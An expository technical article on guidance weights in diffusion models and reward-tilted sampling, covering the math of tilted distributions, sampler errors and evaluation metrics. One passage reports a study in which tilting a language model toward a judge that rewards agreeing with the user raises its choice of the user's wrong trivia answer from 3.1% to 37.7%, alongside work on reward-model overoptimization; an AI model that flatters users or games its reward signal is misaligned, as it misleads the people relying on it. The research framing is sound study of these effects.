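# Guidance weight and the degradation of samples in guided diffusion and decoding

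## How diffusion models generate, and how guidance steers them

Guidance steers a generative model while it produces an output. A generative model is a program that makes new images, text or other data resembling its training examples. It usually builds an output in many small steps, and guidance adds a second signal to the model's own prediction at each step. The signal may come from a classifier that recognises dog breeds, a network that rates how well a picture fits a caption, or a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. The guidance weight is a number that sets how strongly the signal influences the output. Moderate weights make the output match the request better and often look better. Large weights degrade it. Colours become oversaturated, textures repeat, text gets stuck in loops, and some outputs receive a very high rating but look nothing like what the user wanted.

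We call any such rating function, whether a classifier, caption matcher or preference model, a *scorer*. The *prior* is the generative model's distribution over outputs without any scorer's influence.

The two standard guidance methods come from work on diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) made classifier guidance practical, building on earlier demonstrations that a classifier's gradients can condition a diffusion model. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) then removed the need for a separate classifier. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the classifier-free method. Modern text-to-image models still rely on it, typically with one fixed weight for all steps and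 prompts, according to *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026).

### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model is trained by adding an independent random number from a bell curve to every pixel value of a clean image and having a neural network guess the clean image from the noisy one. The standard deviation of the added noise is the noise level, σ. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) describe this process in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Their denoiser, D(x; σ), takes a noisy image x and its noise level, and training minimises the average squared error between its guess and the clean image. In their configuration, pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and σ ranges from 0.002, where the noise is invisible, to 80, where no part of the picture is visible.

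Squared error has a consequence that matters for everything later. Many different clean images could lie behind one noisy image, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, each weighted by how plausible it is. This average is the one-step clean estimate:

x̂₀ = D(x; σ) = E[x₀ | x]

where x₀ stands for the unknown clean image. Take a data set with just two values, −1 and +1, equally common. The best estimate then works out to tanh(x/σ²). For x = 1 and σ = 0.5 it is 0.999, practically a data point. For the same x and σ = 2 it is 0.24, a value that never occurs in the data. With photographs the counterpart of 0.24 is a blur. At the highest noise levels, as Dieleman (2023), in *The geometry of diffusion guidance*, points out, the estimate is basically the mean of the whole data set.

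The denoiser also supplies a direction. Write p(x; σ) for the probability density of noisy images at level σ. Its score function, ∇ log p(x; σ), is the gradient of the log-density: the direction in which a small change to x raises its log-probability fastest. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a scorer's rating.) Nobody can compute the density of natural images, but the score function follows from the clean estimate:

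∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives the short proof in full. The density of noisy images is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each possible clean image x₀. Differentiating a bump multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ². Dividing the sum of these derivatives by p(x; σ) gives the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² over the clean images that could have produced x, which is (E[x₀ | x] − x)/σ². Solving the identity for E[x₀ | x], written x̂₀, gives Tweedie's formula, x̂₀ = x + σ²·∇ log p(x; σ). A network that removes noise well has therefore also learned the score function.

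Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean image. This is equivalent, because the clean image can be estimated as x − σ·ε̂, where ε̂ is the predicted noise in units of σ. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise. For these, *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) gives the estimate x̂₀ = (x − √(1−ᾱ)·ε̂)/√ᾱ, where √ᾱ is the factor by which the original image has shrunk.

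Generation starts from pure noise at the highest σ and lowers the level in steps. The simplest deterministic sampler moves from σ to a smaller σ′ like this:

x′ = (σ′/σ)·x + (1 − σ′/σ)·D(x; σ)

In a step from σ = 10 to σ′ = 8, the new image is 80% the old one and 20% the clean estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate, slightly sharper because its input has less noise, and the cycle repeats until σ reaches zero. Jumping straight to the first estimate would give only the blur. Other samplers add new random noise after every step. The number of steps varies. Karras and colleagues needed 35 runs of the network per image on small pictures, while Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250 on larger ones.

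### Classifier guidance

Suppose the user wants an image of a particular class y, say a corgi, and the diffusion model has learned only images in general. Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(x | y) = p(x)·p(y | x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

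The first term on the right is the score function, which the diffusion model already provides. The second is the gradient of an ordinary classifier's log-probability for the label. Adding a classifier turns an unconditional generator into a conditional one without retraining the generator. The rule holds at every noise level as long as p(y | x) refers to the noisy image, which is why Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images noised by the same diffusion process.

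The guidance weight w multiplies the second term. Since w·∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^w, the weighted sum is the score function of a distribution proportional to p(x)·p(y | x)^w. This distribution is the prior tilted towards images that the classifier rates highly. When w is 0, the condition has no effect, and when w is 1, the distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Above 1, differences in the classifier's ratings count for more than they do under Bayes' rule.

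In the sampler, the weight appears as a shift of the denoising mean. Putting the weighted sum into Tweedie's formula gives

D_w(x; σ) = D(x; σ) + w·σ²·∇ log p(y | x)

so the clean estimate moves along the classifier's gradient by an amount proportional to w and to the noise variance. Dhariwal and Nichol derive the matching result for a sampler with random steps. There the next, slightly less noisy image is a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Conditioning on the label multiplies this Gaussian by the classifier's probability. They approximate the logarithm of that probability by a straight line with slope g around μ, and a Gaussian times the exponential of a straight line is again a Gaussian with the same covariance and with mean μ + Σg. With the weight included, the mean is μ + w·Σg. The approximation needs the log-probability to bend little over the length of one step, a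 reasonable assumption when the steps are many and small.

In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments, a guidance weight of 1 was too low, although in theory it should have been enough. They used an unconditional model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At this weight, the classifier assigned the samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class. Raising the weight brought the probability close to 100% and made the images recognisable. For example, their corgi samples were unconvincing at w = 1 but clearly corgis at w = 10.

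### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans had two objections to using a separate classifier. First, it complicates training, because an off-the-shelf classifier for clean images will not work. Second, following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which nudges an image until a classifier gives it a chosen label regardless of what the image shows. The usual measures of image quality also rely on an image classifier, so guided samples might score well by fooling that classifier rather than by being better images.

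Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses one network in two modes. During training the program blanks out the condition, a class label or a caption, in a random share of the examples, and the network learns to denoise both with and without it. Ho and Salimans tried shares of 10, 20 and 50%; the first two worked about equally well and the third was consistently worse. At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

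D = w·D_cond + (1 − w)·D_uncond

The same formula can be written as D_uncond + w·(D_cond − D_uncond). The sampler starts from the unconditional estimate and moves toward the conditional one, going past it when w exceeds 1.

The difference between the two estimates can replace a classifier's gradient. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y)/p(x), so an image is good evidence for the label if it is much more probable with the label than without. The gradient of the logarithm of this ratio is the conditional score function minus the unconditional one, which by Tweedie's formula equals (D_cond − D_uncond)/σ². Substituting this into the equation for D_w above gives the CFG formula. Dieleman (2022) explains in *Guidance* why this implicit classifier tends to give better directions than a real one. A standard classifier can ignore most of an image and still label it correctly, so its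 gradient may point almost anywhere, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image.

The equivalence is exact only for exact score functions. Ho and Salimans stress that the difference between the outputs of two unconstrained networks need not be the gradient of any function, and that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model through Bayes' rule is not guaranteed to be a good one. They use the first point to defend the method, because a direction that is not the gradient of any classifier cannot be a gradient attack on one. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how the method behaves at large weights, and the case for the method rested on experimental results from the start.

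### Which number is the weight?

From here on, w is the exponent in p(x)·p(y | x)^w, so w = 1 means ordinary conditional sampling. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Two other common conventions give a number smaller by one for the same guidance strength.

Ho and Salimans write the combination as (1 + w)·D_cond − w·D_uncond, where a weight of 0 gives the ordinary conditional model. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) still uses this form. In the second alternative, a classifier guides a model that already takes the label as an input. The label enters through both the model and the classifier, so a classifier scale of s corresponds to w = s + 1.

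Suppose the unconditional estimate of some pixel is 0.1 and the conditional estimate is 0.3. With w = 3, the guided value is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ho and Salimans would call this weight 2 and compute (1 + 2) × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1, which is also 0.7. A perfect classifier applied to the conditional model at scale 2 would add twice the difference of 0.2 to 0.3, again giving 0.7. The difference of one between the conventions matters little at a weight of 8 but a great deal at a weight of 1. Typical settings lie between these values. *Concept Guidance* (2026) lists default scales of 3.5 for the image generator FLUX.1-dev, 4.5 for PixArt-α and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

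### Measuring the result

Experiments on guidance commonly use five measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) runs real and generated images through the image classifier Inception-V3, fits a Gaussian to the features of each set, and reports the distance between the two Gaussians, so lower is better. FD-DINOv2 is the same distance computed on the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region that generated images occupy, so it drops when the generated images lose variety. The Inception Score (IS) is high when Inception-V3 confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the set covers many classes.

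None of these metrics can replace looking at the images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 answers from over 1,000 paid participants, who judged whether images were real or generated by one of 41 models. No existing metric correlated strongly with these human judgements. FID ranked diffusion models below older generators whose images people found less realistic. Stein and colleagues attributed much of the discrepancy to the Inception features and recommended using DINOv2 instead. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) finds the replacement somewhat more reliable but still deficient, because it too compares only fitted Gaussians and combines fidelity and variety into one number. In one of its examples, FD-DINOv2 gives a better score to a model that is worse on separate measures of fidelity and variety, though only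 slightly worse on variety.

For guidance, the merging is the bigger problem, because the weight tends to push fidelity and variety in opposite directions. Dhariwal and Nichol's results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels illustrate this. The weights for their conditional model are converted by adding one.

| Model | Classifier scale | w | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
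| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In the conditional model, precision and IS rise up to w = 11 while recall falls by half. FID, which reflects both changes, is best at w = 2 and then worsens. The two rows at w = 1 would describe the same distribution if the classifier and denoisers were perfect, but their FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94. The weight fixes the target distribution only in theory, and the actual samples depend heavily on which learned function supplies the gradient.

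## The distribution that a guidance weight asks for

A classifier outputs a probability, so it fits directly into p(x)·p(y | x)^w. Many other scorers output a number on a scale of their own, such as a rating of how attractive a picture is. The formula covers them too once the rating r(x) takes the place of the log-probability:

p_w(x) = p(x)·exp(w·r(x)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the average of exp(w·r(x)) over samples from the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the tilted distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this distribution as the common target of the guidance methods it reviews. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same target for off-the-shelf loss functions, with minus the loss as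 the rating. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses it with a judge that rates how well an image satisfies a prompt, and chooses a separate weight for each prompt.

For two outputs a and b, the constant Z(w) cancels:

p_w(a) / p_w(b) = [p(a) / p(b)]·exp(w·(r(a) − r(b)))

Adding a constant to every rating therefore changes nothing. Multiplying every rating by ten has the same effect as multiplying w by ten, so a weight of 5 on one scorer is not comparable with a weight of 5 on another. The formula also gives how much higher a rating must be to offset a lower prior probability. Suppose a is 1,000 times less probable than b under the prior. At w = 1, a's rating must be 6.9 higher than b's for the two to be equally probable under the guided distribution, since ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. At w = 10, it must be only 0.69 higher.

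### The same distribution as the answer to an optimization problem

Suppose an engineer may choose any distribution q over outputs, and wants a high average rating without moving far from the prior. The usual measure of the distance moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x) / p(x))]

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The engineer's objective is then

J(q) = w·E_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p)

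Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into E_q[log(p(x)·exp(w·r(x)) / q(x))]. By the definition of the tilted distribution, p(x)·exp(w·r(x)) equals Z(w)·p_w(x). Substituting this gives

J(q) = log Z(w) − KL(q‖p_w)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q = p_w and lowers J for every other q, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer.

Dividing the objective by w gives E_q[r(x)] − (1/w)·KL(q‖p), the usual form in work on fine-tuning language models. Dymetman (2026) writes β for 1/w in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, while Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) write β for w itself in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The result is much older than either paper. Physicists know the tilted form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the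 2000s to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with p(x) as the prior and exp(w·r(x)) as the evidence. They also separate choosing a target distribution from drawing samples from it, either of which can go wrong while the other is fine.

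The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to w is the average rating under p_w, and the second derivative is the variance of that rating. Variance is never negative, so under exact sampling the average rating cannot fall as w rises. This holds even when the scorer is bad, so a rising rating in an experiment is not evidence that the outputs are improving.

### Very large weights

If r(a) is higher than r(b), the ratio p_w(a)/p_w(b) grows without bound as w grows. In the limit, all the probability is on the top-rated outputs, however rare they were under the prior.

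How drastically a large guidance weight w changes the distribution depends on the ratings. Dymetman studies scorers that only accept or reject outputs. In one example, the prior gives three acceptable outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two unacceptable ones 0.25 each. As w grows, the distribution approaches the prior restricted to the acceptable outputs, with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so their relative proportions are unchanged. These outputs already hold 99.3% of the probability at w = 5, so raising w to 100 makes almost no difference. With graded ratings and a single best output, all the probability goes to that output in the limit, and every sample is the same. If ratings approach a maximum that no output reaches, the probability keeps shifting toward higher-rated outputs without converging to a limiting distribution.

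Korbak and colleagues stress that the collapse onto one output would happen even if the ratings captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody would want a language model that can write only its single best text. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) similarly points out that maximizing the rating alone in diffusion models discards the information in the pretrained model.

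The outputs that the classifier rates highest are also not the most typical of their class. Ho and Salimans computed the tilted distribution for three classes in the plane, each a round Gaussian. Typical members of a class lie around the middle of its Gaussian, but the classifier is most confident on the side facing away from the other two classes. As the guidance weight increased, each class's distribution moved in that direction and most of its probability ended up in a smaller area.

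### Two calculations with a bell-curve prior

Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and the rating is r(x) = x. The log-density of the tilted distribution is then −x²/2 + w·x plus a constant. Completing the square turns this into −(x − w)²/2 plus another constant, so the tilted distribution is normal with mean w and standard deviation 1. At w = 10, its mean is ten standard deviations above the prior's. A sample from the prior exceeds 10 with probability about 10⁻²³.

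Now let the rating be the log-probability from a simple classifier, r(x) = −log(1 + e^(−x)). This is the logarithm of the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Setting the derivative of −x²/2 + w·r(x) to zero gives x·(1 + e^x) = w, which is easy to solve numerically.

| w | Peak, linear rating | Peak, log-sigmoid rating | Classifier's probability at that peak | Share of prior samples beyond that peak |
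|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.63 | 84% | 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.36 | 97% | 0.04% |

A hundredfold increase in weight moves the second peak by about three standard deviations. The distribution also narrows, so the samples become less varied well before they become strange. Near the peak, the standard deviation is about 0.90 at w = 1, 0.65 at w = 10 and 0.49 at w = 100, whereas with the linear rating it stays at 1.

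The difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. At x = 3.36 the classifier's probability is already 97%, and moving farther out can add at most 0.034 to the rating, or 3.4 after multiplication by w = 100. The loss from the prior, x²/2, grows faster and faster. With the linear rating, each further unit of x adds another w.

The ceiling also limits how much more probable guidance can make any single output. If no rating exceeds 0, the ratio p_w(x)/p(x) is at most 1/Z(w). For a classifier at w = 1, Z is the overall probability of the class, so if the class makes up a thousandth of the prior, an image can become at most 1,000 times as probable. This cap rises as w grows, whereas the linear rating has no cap at any positive weight. Some work on guidance assumes a ceiling. For example, *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*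 (2025) assumes that ratings lie between a fixed negative number and 0.

Classifier-free guidance has the same ceiling if its two denoisers are exact, because the log-ratio it follows is then a log-probability plus a constant.

If the rating is unbounded, the tilted distribution may not exist. This does not happen in the linear example because the normal prior falls off faster than exp(w·x) rises, which keeps Z(w) finite. If the prior's density fell only like e^(−|x|), Z(w) would be infinite for all w ≥ 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine ratings with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. They prove that distributions can then have an arbitrarily high average rating while staying arbitrarily close to the prior in KL divergence, so the objective J has no maximum at any positive weight.

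Unbounded ratings are not always harmful, though. Kwa and colleagues also show that true quality grows without limit as w does if the rating is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which they expect real reward models to violate.

### When an overrated region takes over

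Both calculations assume that the rating is correct. But a scorer can overrate some small region of outputs, such as images with a texture that it misclassifies as fur. Shen and colleagues report a real case of overrating, in which they guided an image model towards the class "indigo bird" with a classifier trained on clean photographs. In one failed attempt, the classifier's loss was still low.

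Let the region have prior probability ε, let its rating exceed that of all other outputs by Δ, and set the rating of those other outputs to 0. After tilting, the region has weight ε·exp(w·Δ) and everything else has weight 1 − ε. The region holds more than half of the probability when

w > ln((1 − ε)/ε) / Δ

Dandapanthula and colleagues use this threshold in a model with a few rare bad outputs that a judge overrates. For ε of one in a million and Δ = 2, the threshold is 13.8/2, or about 6.9. The region's share rises abruptly around it, from 2% at w = 5 to 14% at w = 6, 55% at w = 7 and 90% at w = 8. Someone who raises the weight in steps and sees no trouble at 5 therefore has little warning of the problem at 8.

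Testing the scorer on samples from the prior gives little warning either, because the scorer would look almost perfect. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, the mean squared error on such samples is ε·(1 + Δ)², which is 9 × 10⁻⁶ for these numbers.

They also did the calculation for a real language model, which answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Without tilting, it chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting it at w = 4 towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. With only two answers, the tilted distribution can be calculated exactly, so the increase did not come from imperfect sampling or training. Labelling both answers to every question took more than 14,000 draws from the original model, because the wrong answers were so rare.

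The threshold depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them can raise or lower it. One assumption is that the prior is exact. Karras and colleagues argue that trained diffusion models spread their probability too widely and produce unlikely, broken images more often than the data warrant. If this raises ε from one in a million to one in a thousand, the threshold falls from 6.9 to 3.5.

The formula also gives all other outputs the same rating, which understates their combined probability under guidance. If their ratings instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the weight also favors the highest-rated of them, and the condition becomes w·Δ − w²s²/2 > ln((1 − ε)/ε). For s = 0.3, the threshold for w rises from 6.9 to 8.6. For s = 0.4, the region never holds most of the probability, because highly rated ordinary outputs outweigh it at every w. The formula also describes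 exact samples from p_w, which practical samplers do not produce.

### Very small probabilities in high dimensions

A specific kind of image or text can be much rarer than one in a million. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, and the probability of an unusual configuration can shrink exponentially with the number of values. When it does, the takeover weight grows in proportion to the number of values if Δ stays fixed, because the weight depends on ln(1/ε).

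Kwa and colleagues searched for 133-token texts that a reward model would rate highly. The best one had a rating of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's ordinary output. Its log-probability under the language model was −1339.7, so the formula gives a takeover weight of about 703. Producing this text even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average rating by roughly 0.02. Choosing well-rated ordinary texts raises the average far more for the same divergence. The figure of 703 is for one exact string. If a great many similar strings earned the same rating, their probabilities would add up and the threshold would be lower.

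Even at a weight far below 1, a small preference spread over the whole image can move samples far from the prior. High dimension does not prevent this when the rating advantage grows with the dimension. If the 12,288 pixel values are independent standard normal variables and the rating is their sum, each pixel behaves like the linear example, and w = 0.1 moves each mean by 0.1. That shift is too small to make any single pixel look unusual. But the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.009 under the prior, so the overall brightness moves by eleven standard deviations.

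### Realism and prior probability

People often explain guidance by saying that the prior keeps samples realistic while the scorer steers them. Uehara and colleagues write that the KL term "ensures the naturalness of the generated samples". Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving a language model's fluency and diversity.

The statement describes the log-sigmoid example fairly well up to large weights, and the accept-or-reject scorer at any weight. It is false for the linear rating at w = 10, where the samples lie in a region that has very little probability under the prior, even though the prior is exact. For the overrated region, it is true only below the threshold. The only unconditional guarantee is that an output with zero prior probability keeps zero probability at every w. This is of little use in practice because a standard language model gives every string of tokens nonzero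 probability.

The phrase has a second problem, which is what a high prior density means. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that searches for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. It returned cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On small images, none of the 512 ordinary samples had a higher density than the sampler's output. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density.

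Ordinary sampling never returns such pictures because the probability of a region is its density times its volume, and there are vastly more detailed images than blank ones. The density of the 12,288 normal variables is likewise highest where all of them are 0, yet samples lie at a distance of about 111 from that point. If a rating favours flat, simple images, which already have high density, only their small volume keeps them rare, and a large enough w can outweigh that.

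Suppose a classifier gives typical images of the requested class a probability of 90%. Its log-probability for any other image can be higher by at most ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, so a region with a prior probability of one in a million would need a weight above 130 to dominate the tilted distribution. If adversarial patterns appear at an ordinary weight such as w = 10, then the classifier gives typical images a probability well below 90%, or the learned prior gives the patterns far more probability than the data do, or the sampler is not drawing from the tilted distribution.

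## Why guided sampling misses that distribution

Guided samples can end up off-distribution, outside the region where the training data put appreciable probability, for three reasons. The tilted distribution may itself have moved there, as in the calculations above. The sampler may fail to draw from the tilted distribution. Or the denoiser may make errors because guidance has produced noisy images unlike those it was trained on. The last two problems can occur even at weights where the tilted distribution stays within that region.

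### Tilting and noising in the wrong order

To end at a chosen clean distribution, a diffusion sampler should follow the score function of that distribution with noise added, at every noise level. For a tilted target, this means tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the noisy prior p(x; σ).

The order matters because many clean images could lie behind one noisy image. The correct probability of the label for a noisy image x is the average of its probabilities for the clean images x₀ that could have produced x. Guidance therefore follows the score function of

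p(x; σ)·(E[p(y | x₀) | x])^w

whereas adding noise to the tilted clean distribution gives, up to a constant,

p(x; σ)·E[p(y | x₀)^w | x]

Guidance averages the classifier's probability over the clean images that could have produced x, then raises that average to the power w, when it should raise each probability to the power w before averaging. The two results agree at w = 0 and w = 1, and as σ approaches zero, when only one clean image remains plausible. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose two clean images are equally likely to have produced x, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At w = 3, guidance uses 0.5³ = 0.125, but the correct factor is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 0.365. Noisy images that could still turn into excellent examples therefore get too little probability, and the sampler moves away from them too early.

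*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the missing factor as a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the condition changes the set of plausible clean images. The gradient of this divergence pushes samples apart, which keeps them varied, and it shrinks like σ² as the noise level σ approaches zero. Moufad and colleagues also prove, for a Gaussian example, that the densities guidance uses are not the noisy versions of any clean distribution. Karras and colleagues had already attributed distorted sampling paths, and samples that miss whole parts of the distribution, to this mismatch.

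### A Gaussian example worked by hand

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves one case exactly. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the outputs that meet the condition are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The tilted log-density is −w·x²/2 − (1 − w)·x²/4, which simplifies to −(w + 1)·x²/4, so the target has variance 2/(w + 1).

Noise adds σ² to both original variances. The guided score function is then

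−x·[w/(1 + σ²) + (1 − w)/(2 + σ²)]

which belongs to a Gaussian with variance (1 + σ²)(2 + σ²)/(1 + w + σ²). At w = 3 and σ = 1 this variance is 1.2. The target with the same noise added has variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so guidance pulls samples towards zero harder than it should. Carried down to σ = 0 in infinitely small steps, the deterministic sampler produces a variance of 2^(1−w). A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step produces (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1), which at large w is about half the target's variance.

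| w | Target's standard deviation | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler | Weight whose target the deterministic sampler hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 255 |

In this example, the deterministic sampler at w = 3 draws exactly from the distribution that theory gives for w = 7. At w = 8, tilting alone would narrow the standard deviation from 1 to 0.47, but the sampler narrows it further, to 0.09. Both denoisers are exact, so better training would not correct this.

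Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, for infinitely small steps, each step of the stochastic sampler with CFG at weight w is the same as one deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional model followed by one Langevin step on the noisy tilted distribution with weight 2w − 1. A Langevin step moves a sample slightly along a score function and adds a little noise. Repeating this step long enough at a fixed noise level produces samples from the distribution with that score function, but one step is too few to reach it before the noise level changes. The theorem does not cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common, and it gives no general formula for where the samples end up.

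### Two classes on a line

When two classes never overlap, a perfect classifier assigns every clean image a probability of 1 or 0 for the requested class. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive w. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guided samples in one dimension still pile up at the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class. This happens because noise makes the classes overlap, which gives the noisy classifier a slope that the clean one lacks.

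They also treat two overlapping classes, each normal with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. Let a be the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the data, so that a rises from 0 to 1 during generation. When guidance aims at the class on the right, their deterministic sampler simplifies to

dx/da = w − (w − 1)·tanh(a·x)

At w = 1 the speed is always 1, so every starting value moves right by 1, and the initial noise, centred at 0, becomes the correct class. With a larger weight, the sample starts at speed w and slows down only when a·x reaches about 1. Until then x is roughly w·a, so a·x reaches 1 near a = 1/√w, where x is about √w. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that at large weights nearly all samples end beyond about √w, which matches this estimate.

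The excess is already large at w = 10. In a numerical solution of the equation, half the samples end beyond 3.5, but the tilted distribution, which peaks at 1.65, has only between 1 and 2% of its probability there. A sampler with exact denoisers can even lose a whole cluster of the requested class, as *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates in one dimension at w = 6.

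Results for two classes on a line do not necessarily hold for many classes in many dimensions. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), the pile-up at the edge then affects only "surface classes", those on the outside of the whole arrangement, whereas two classes on a line are both on the outside.

### Does the distortion vanish in high dimension?

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the distortion is largely a low-dimensional effect. They study Gaussian classes whose centres move apart in proportion to √d as the number of dimensions d grows. Early in generation, the sample could still join any class, and guidance pushes it towards the requested one. Once it has joined, the other classes have practically no density nearby, so the unconditional and conditional scores are equal and guidance has no further effect. The rest of generation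 is ordinary conditional sampling, which erases the early push. For finite d, they find a relative overshoot of order 1/√d. In their simulations at w = 16, the overshoot is obvious in 2 dimensions and practically absent in 200.

This analysis uses a stochastic sampler, and its result depends on that choice. Along the line joining two class centres, the deterministic sampler obeys the same equation as before, with a·√d in place of a. After the early push, the sample's speed returns to 1, and nothing afterwards reverses the overshoot. At w = 10 the middle sample ends about 2.5 within-class standard deviations past the class centre, whatever the dimension. In 200 dimensions this hardly changes the sample's overall distance from the centre, but it is a large shift in the one direction that distinguishes the classes.

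The other assumptions are exact score functions and well-separated classes. Under these assumptions the tilted distribution barely depends on w, so even a very large weight would leave the finished images almost unchanged. In practice, the images change visibly as the weight rises, so the assumptions cannot all hold.

One likely reason is that captions overlap, because they describe things at several levels of detail. Sampling may determine that an image shows a dog long before it determines the breed, so guidance has more time to affect the sample. In Pavasovic and colleagues' simulations, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores was larger and lasted longer with eight classes than with two. Another likely reason is that the networks are imperfect. Karras and colleagues argue that the unconditional denoiser fits the data less well than the conditional one, so their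 outputs can differ even after the class is determined.

The remedy from Pavasovic and colleagues also suggests that ordinary guidance distorts the output of real models, because a high-dimensional model that already sampled from the right distribution would have had less to gain from it. Their method weakens guidance as the difference between the two score functions shrinks. On DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, it raised recall from 0.575 to 0.596 and improved FID from 2.24 to 2.09.

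### Noisy images the denoiser has not met

Karras and colleagues point out that the network is trained only on real images with noise added. During generation, its inputs are its own intermediate results, and it may perform poorly on unlikely ones. Guidance makes these more common. In Chidambaram and colleagues' analysis of non-overlapping classes, a strongly guided sample moves far past the edge of its class before returning.

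They use this swing to show how a small training error can become a large sampling error. In their construction, the learned score functions are wrong only in the far tails, where noisy training images almost never lie, so the average error is tiny. But the guided sample enters the tails and gets stuck there, never returning to the data. They prove that for any average error above zero, however small, a large enough weight can cause this. The proof does not show that such a weight is close to the ones people use.

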